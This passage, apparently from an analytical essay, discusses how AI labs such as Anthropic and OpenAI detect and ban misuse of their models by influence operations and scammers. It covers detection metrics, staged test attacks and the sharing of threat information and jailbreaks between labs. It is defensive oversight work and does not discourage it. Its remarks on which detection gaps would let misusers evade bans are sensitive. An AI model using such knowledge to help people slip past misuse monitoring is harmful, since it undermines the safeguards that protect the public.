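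Anthropic then banned the account and the agency, and built new detections based on the network's behavior. It published a sample of the fake outlets and the identifier of the shared deployment so that social media companies could look for the rest. The agency can replace the domains cheaply, but rebuilding 70 sites so that nothing connects them would take more work.

Anthropic doesn't give the date of the ban, but the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onward. The ban therefore came at least eleven weeks after September 11 and at least four months after most of the fake accounts appeared. Anthropic says it stopped the network early, meaning before the sites had a real audience. That is accurate, but a SOC manager who asked for the time to detect would want the number of months.

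Other cases include even less detail. Anthropic says that one attacker used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks, but it doesn't say when it first noticed the activity.

### What the published cases leave out

Anthropic reports on cases because they are notable, so a thousand ordinary refund scams may never appear in its reports, even if together they do more harm than one spy ring.

The larger problem is that the collection leaves out operations nobody caught. A detection rate, like recall, depends on the total number of operations, which can't be worked out from the caught ones alone. The collection also overrepresents careless people. Some of the Cambodian scammers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer." Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but named their own institutions in conversation with Claude. A more disciplined group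 could have done the same work without leaving such clues.

This affects the lessons people draw from the reports. Anthropic observes that influence operations often fail to reach a real audience. That may be true, but a lab that catches operations while they are still being built will mostly see ones without an audience. Similarly, only one case in the September report, an attempt to copy a model, involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Perhaps the extra safeguards on those models work, or misusers prefer cheaper models, or misuse of the strongest models is harder to find.

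A lab can use outside tips to estimate how much it misses. Of the nine influence operations in the September report, Anthropic found seven through its own detections and investigations and two through tips. When a journalist or another company exposes an operation that used Claude, Anthropic could also record whether it had already found the operation. If outsiders exposed 20 in a year and the lab had already found eight, its estimated detection rate would be 40%. The true rate would probably be lower, because careless operations are easier for everyone to find.

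### What a lab could measure and publish

SOC managers judge their detection by a few standard measures. Time to detect runs from the attacker's first action to its discovery, and time to respond runs from discovery to containment. If the first alert counts as the discovery, the SOC in the 2021 break-in at the Illinois center took two minutes to detect the intruder and 3 hours 27 minutes to respond.

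Averages of these times can get worse even when a SOC improves. Suppose a SOC found ten intruders after two days each, and a new rule then reveals an eleventh who has been inside for 300 days. The average time to detect jumps from two days to 29. The median stays at two days, so it is the better number to publish, together with the number of cases.

| Measure | What labs have published | What a lab could publish safely |
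|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Dates for a few chosen cases | The yearly median and the number of cases |
| Time to respond | OpenAI's 35 seconds for stopping a research model, which doesn't concern misuse by customers | The median time from first flag to ban |
| Coverage of known methods | The kinds of request that Anthropic's cyber classifiers target | The share of listed methods with a tested detector |
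| Planted test attacks | Results of attacks on individual classifiers | The share of staged operations caught |

None of these figures would show a fraudster how to avoid a ban, but a list of the methods that have no detector would, so the lab should publish only the total. Coverage is also the easiest measure to inflate, because a SOC can claim to cover a technique when it has only one rule that catches one version of it.

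Planted attacks are the most informative. Testers could open ordinary accounts, stage a romance scam or an intrusion against a server the lab owns, and see whether the misuse team finds them and how long it takes. This tests the whole process, from the classifier through the reviewers to the ban. If the team caught 30 of 40 staged operations, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is far more than outsiders know now.

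Publishing a low detection rate could attract misusers. If a lab announced that it caught only one in five staged romance scams, scammers would have a good reason to use its models. The lab could avoid this by publishing one combined figure for several kinds of misuse, waiting until it has fixed the worst gaps, and giving the details to an independent auditor. Some labs may still prefer to publish nothing because a low figure is embarrassing, and outsiders can't easily tell that motive from a security concern.

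### Sharing between labs

Someone banned by one lab can move to another, so a case is more useful if several labs learn from it. As an example of the scale of sharing in ordinary cybersecurity, Brown (2026) reports in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* that his company alone sends several thousand indicators a week to the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance.

Labs do pass each other tips. OpenAI told Anthropic about a user in Kenya who kept returning to OpenAI's platform. Anthropic investigated, found the campaign that ordered posts in batches of 50, banned the account and built a new detection. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a case that began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI then sent further signals to other companies and the authorities. Public reports can also help other labs investigate. In 2025, OpenAI used one of Anthropic's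 reports to link an operation to a group that it had already disrupted.

The formal channel is narrower. Six companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three subjects:

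- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks;
- threats of unauthorized access to models or manipulation of them;
- model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. A jailbreak that gets a model to write malware clearly fits one of the three categories, but a romance scammer who asks ChatGPT to translate his messages doesn't seem to fit any of them. Sharing information about the most common kinds of misuse may therefore depend on informal tips.

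Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged jailbreak collections, information about security flaws, and safety procedures, according to its *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum says this has improved their safeguards but gives no numbers. It plans to try sharing with companies that aren't members. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reports that in April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced they would also use the Forum to exchange information about Chinese efforts to copy their models. Their commercial interest in preventing this copying probably made agreement easier.

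The Forum wants to keep this exchange separate from mandatory reporting, because companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. The Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, but its argument is reasonable. It also recommends voluntary channels for near misses. Much of the misuse that a lab stops in time belongs in those channels, since the reporting laws mostly leave it out.

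The American government has made less progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told three federal bodies to set up an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC), Cybersecurity Dive reported. Many industries already have such a center, through which members warn each other of attacks. In February 2026 a CISA official said talks were continuing and he knew of no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). No one seems to have announced since then that the center has opened. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC argues for using the existing centers instead.

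Newer American efforts concentrate on software flaws and attacks on essential services. A group announced in July brings together AI developers and providers of such services to share information about vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), a federal task force discussed in November how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was then close to expiring. A bank's report of an attack could help a lab find the account behind it, but only if somebody passes the report to the lab.

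More sharing would also spread mistakes. If every lab automatically banned any account that another lab had banned, a penetration tester whom one reviewer misjudged would lose access to all the leading models and might have to appeal to each company separately. A lab can avoid this by treating another lab's ban as an alert, as Anthropic did in the Kenyan case, and checking its own records for evidence before acting.
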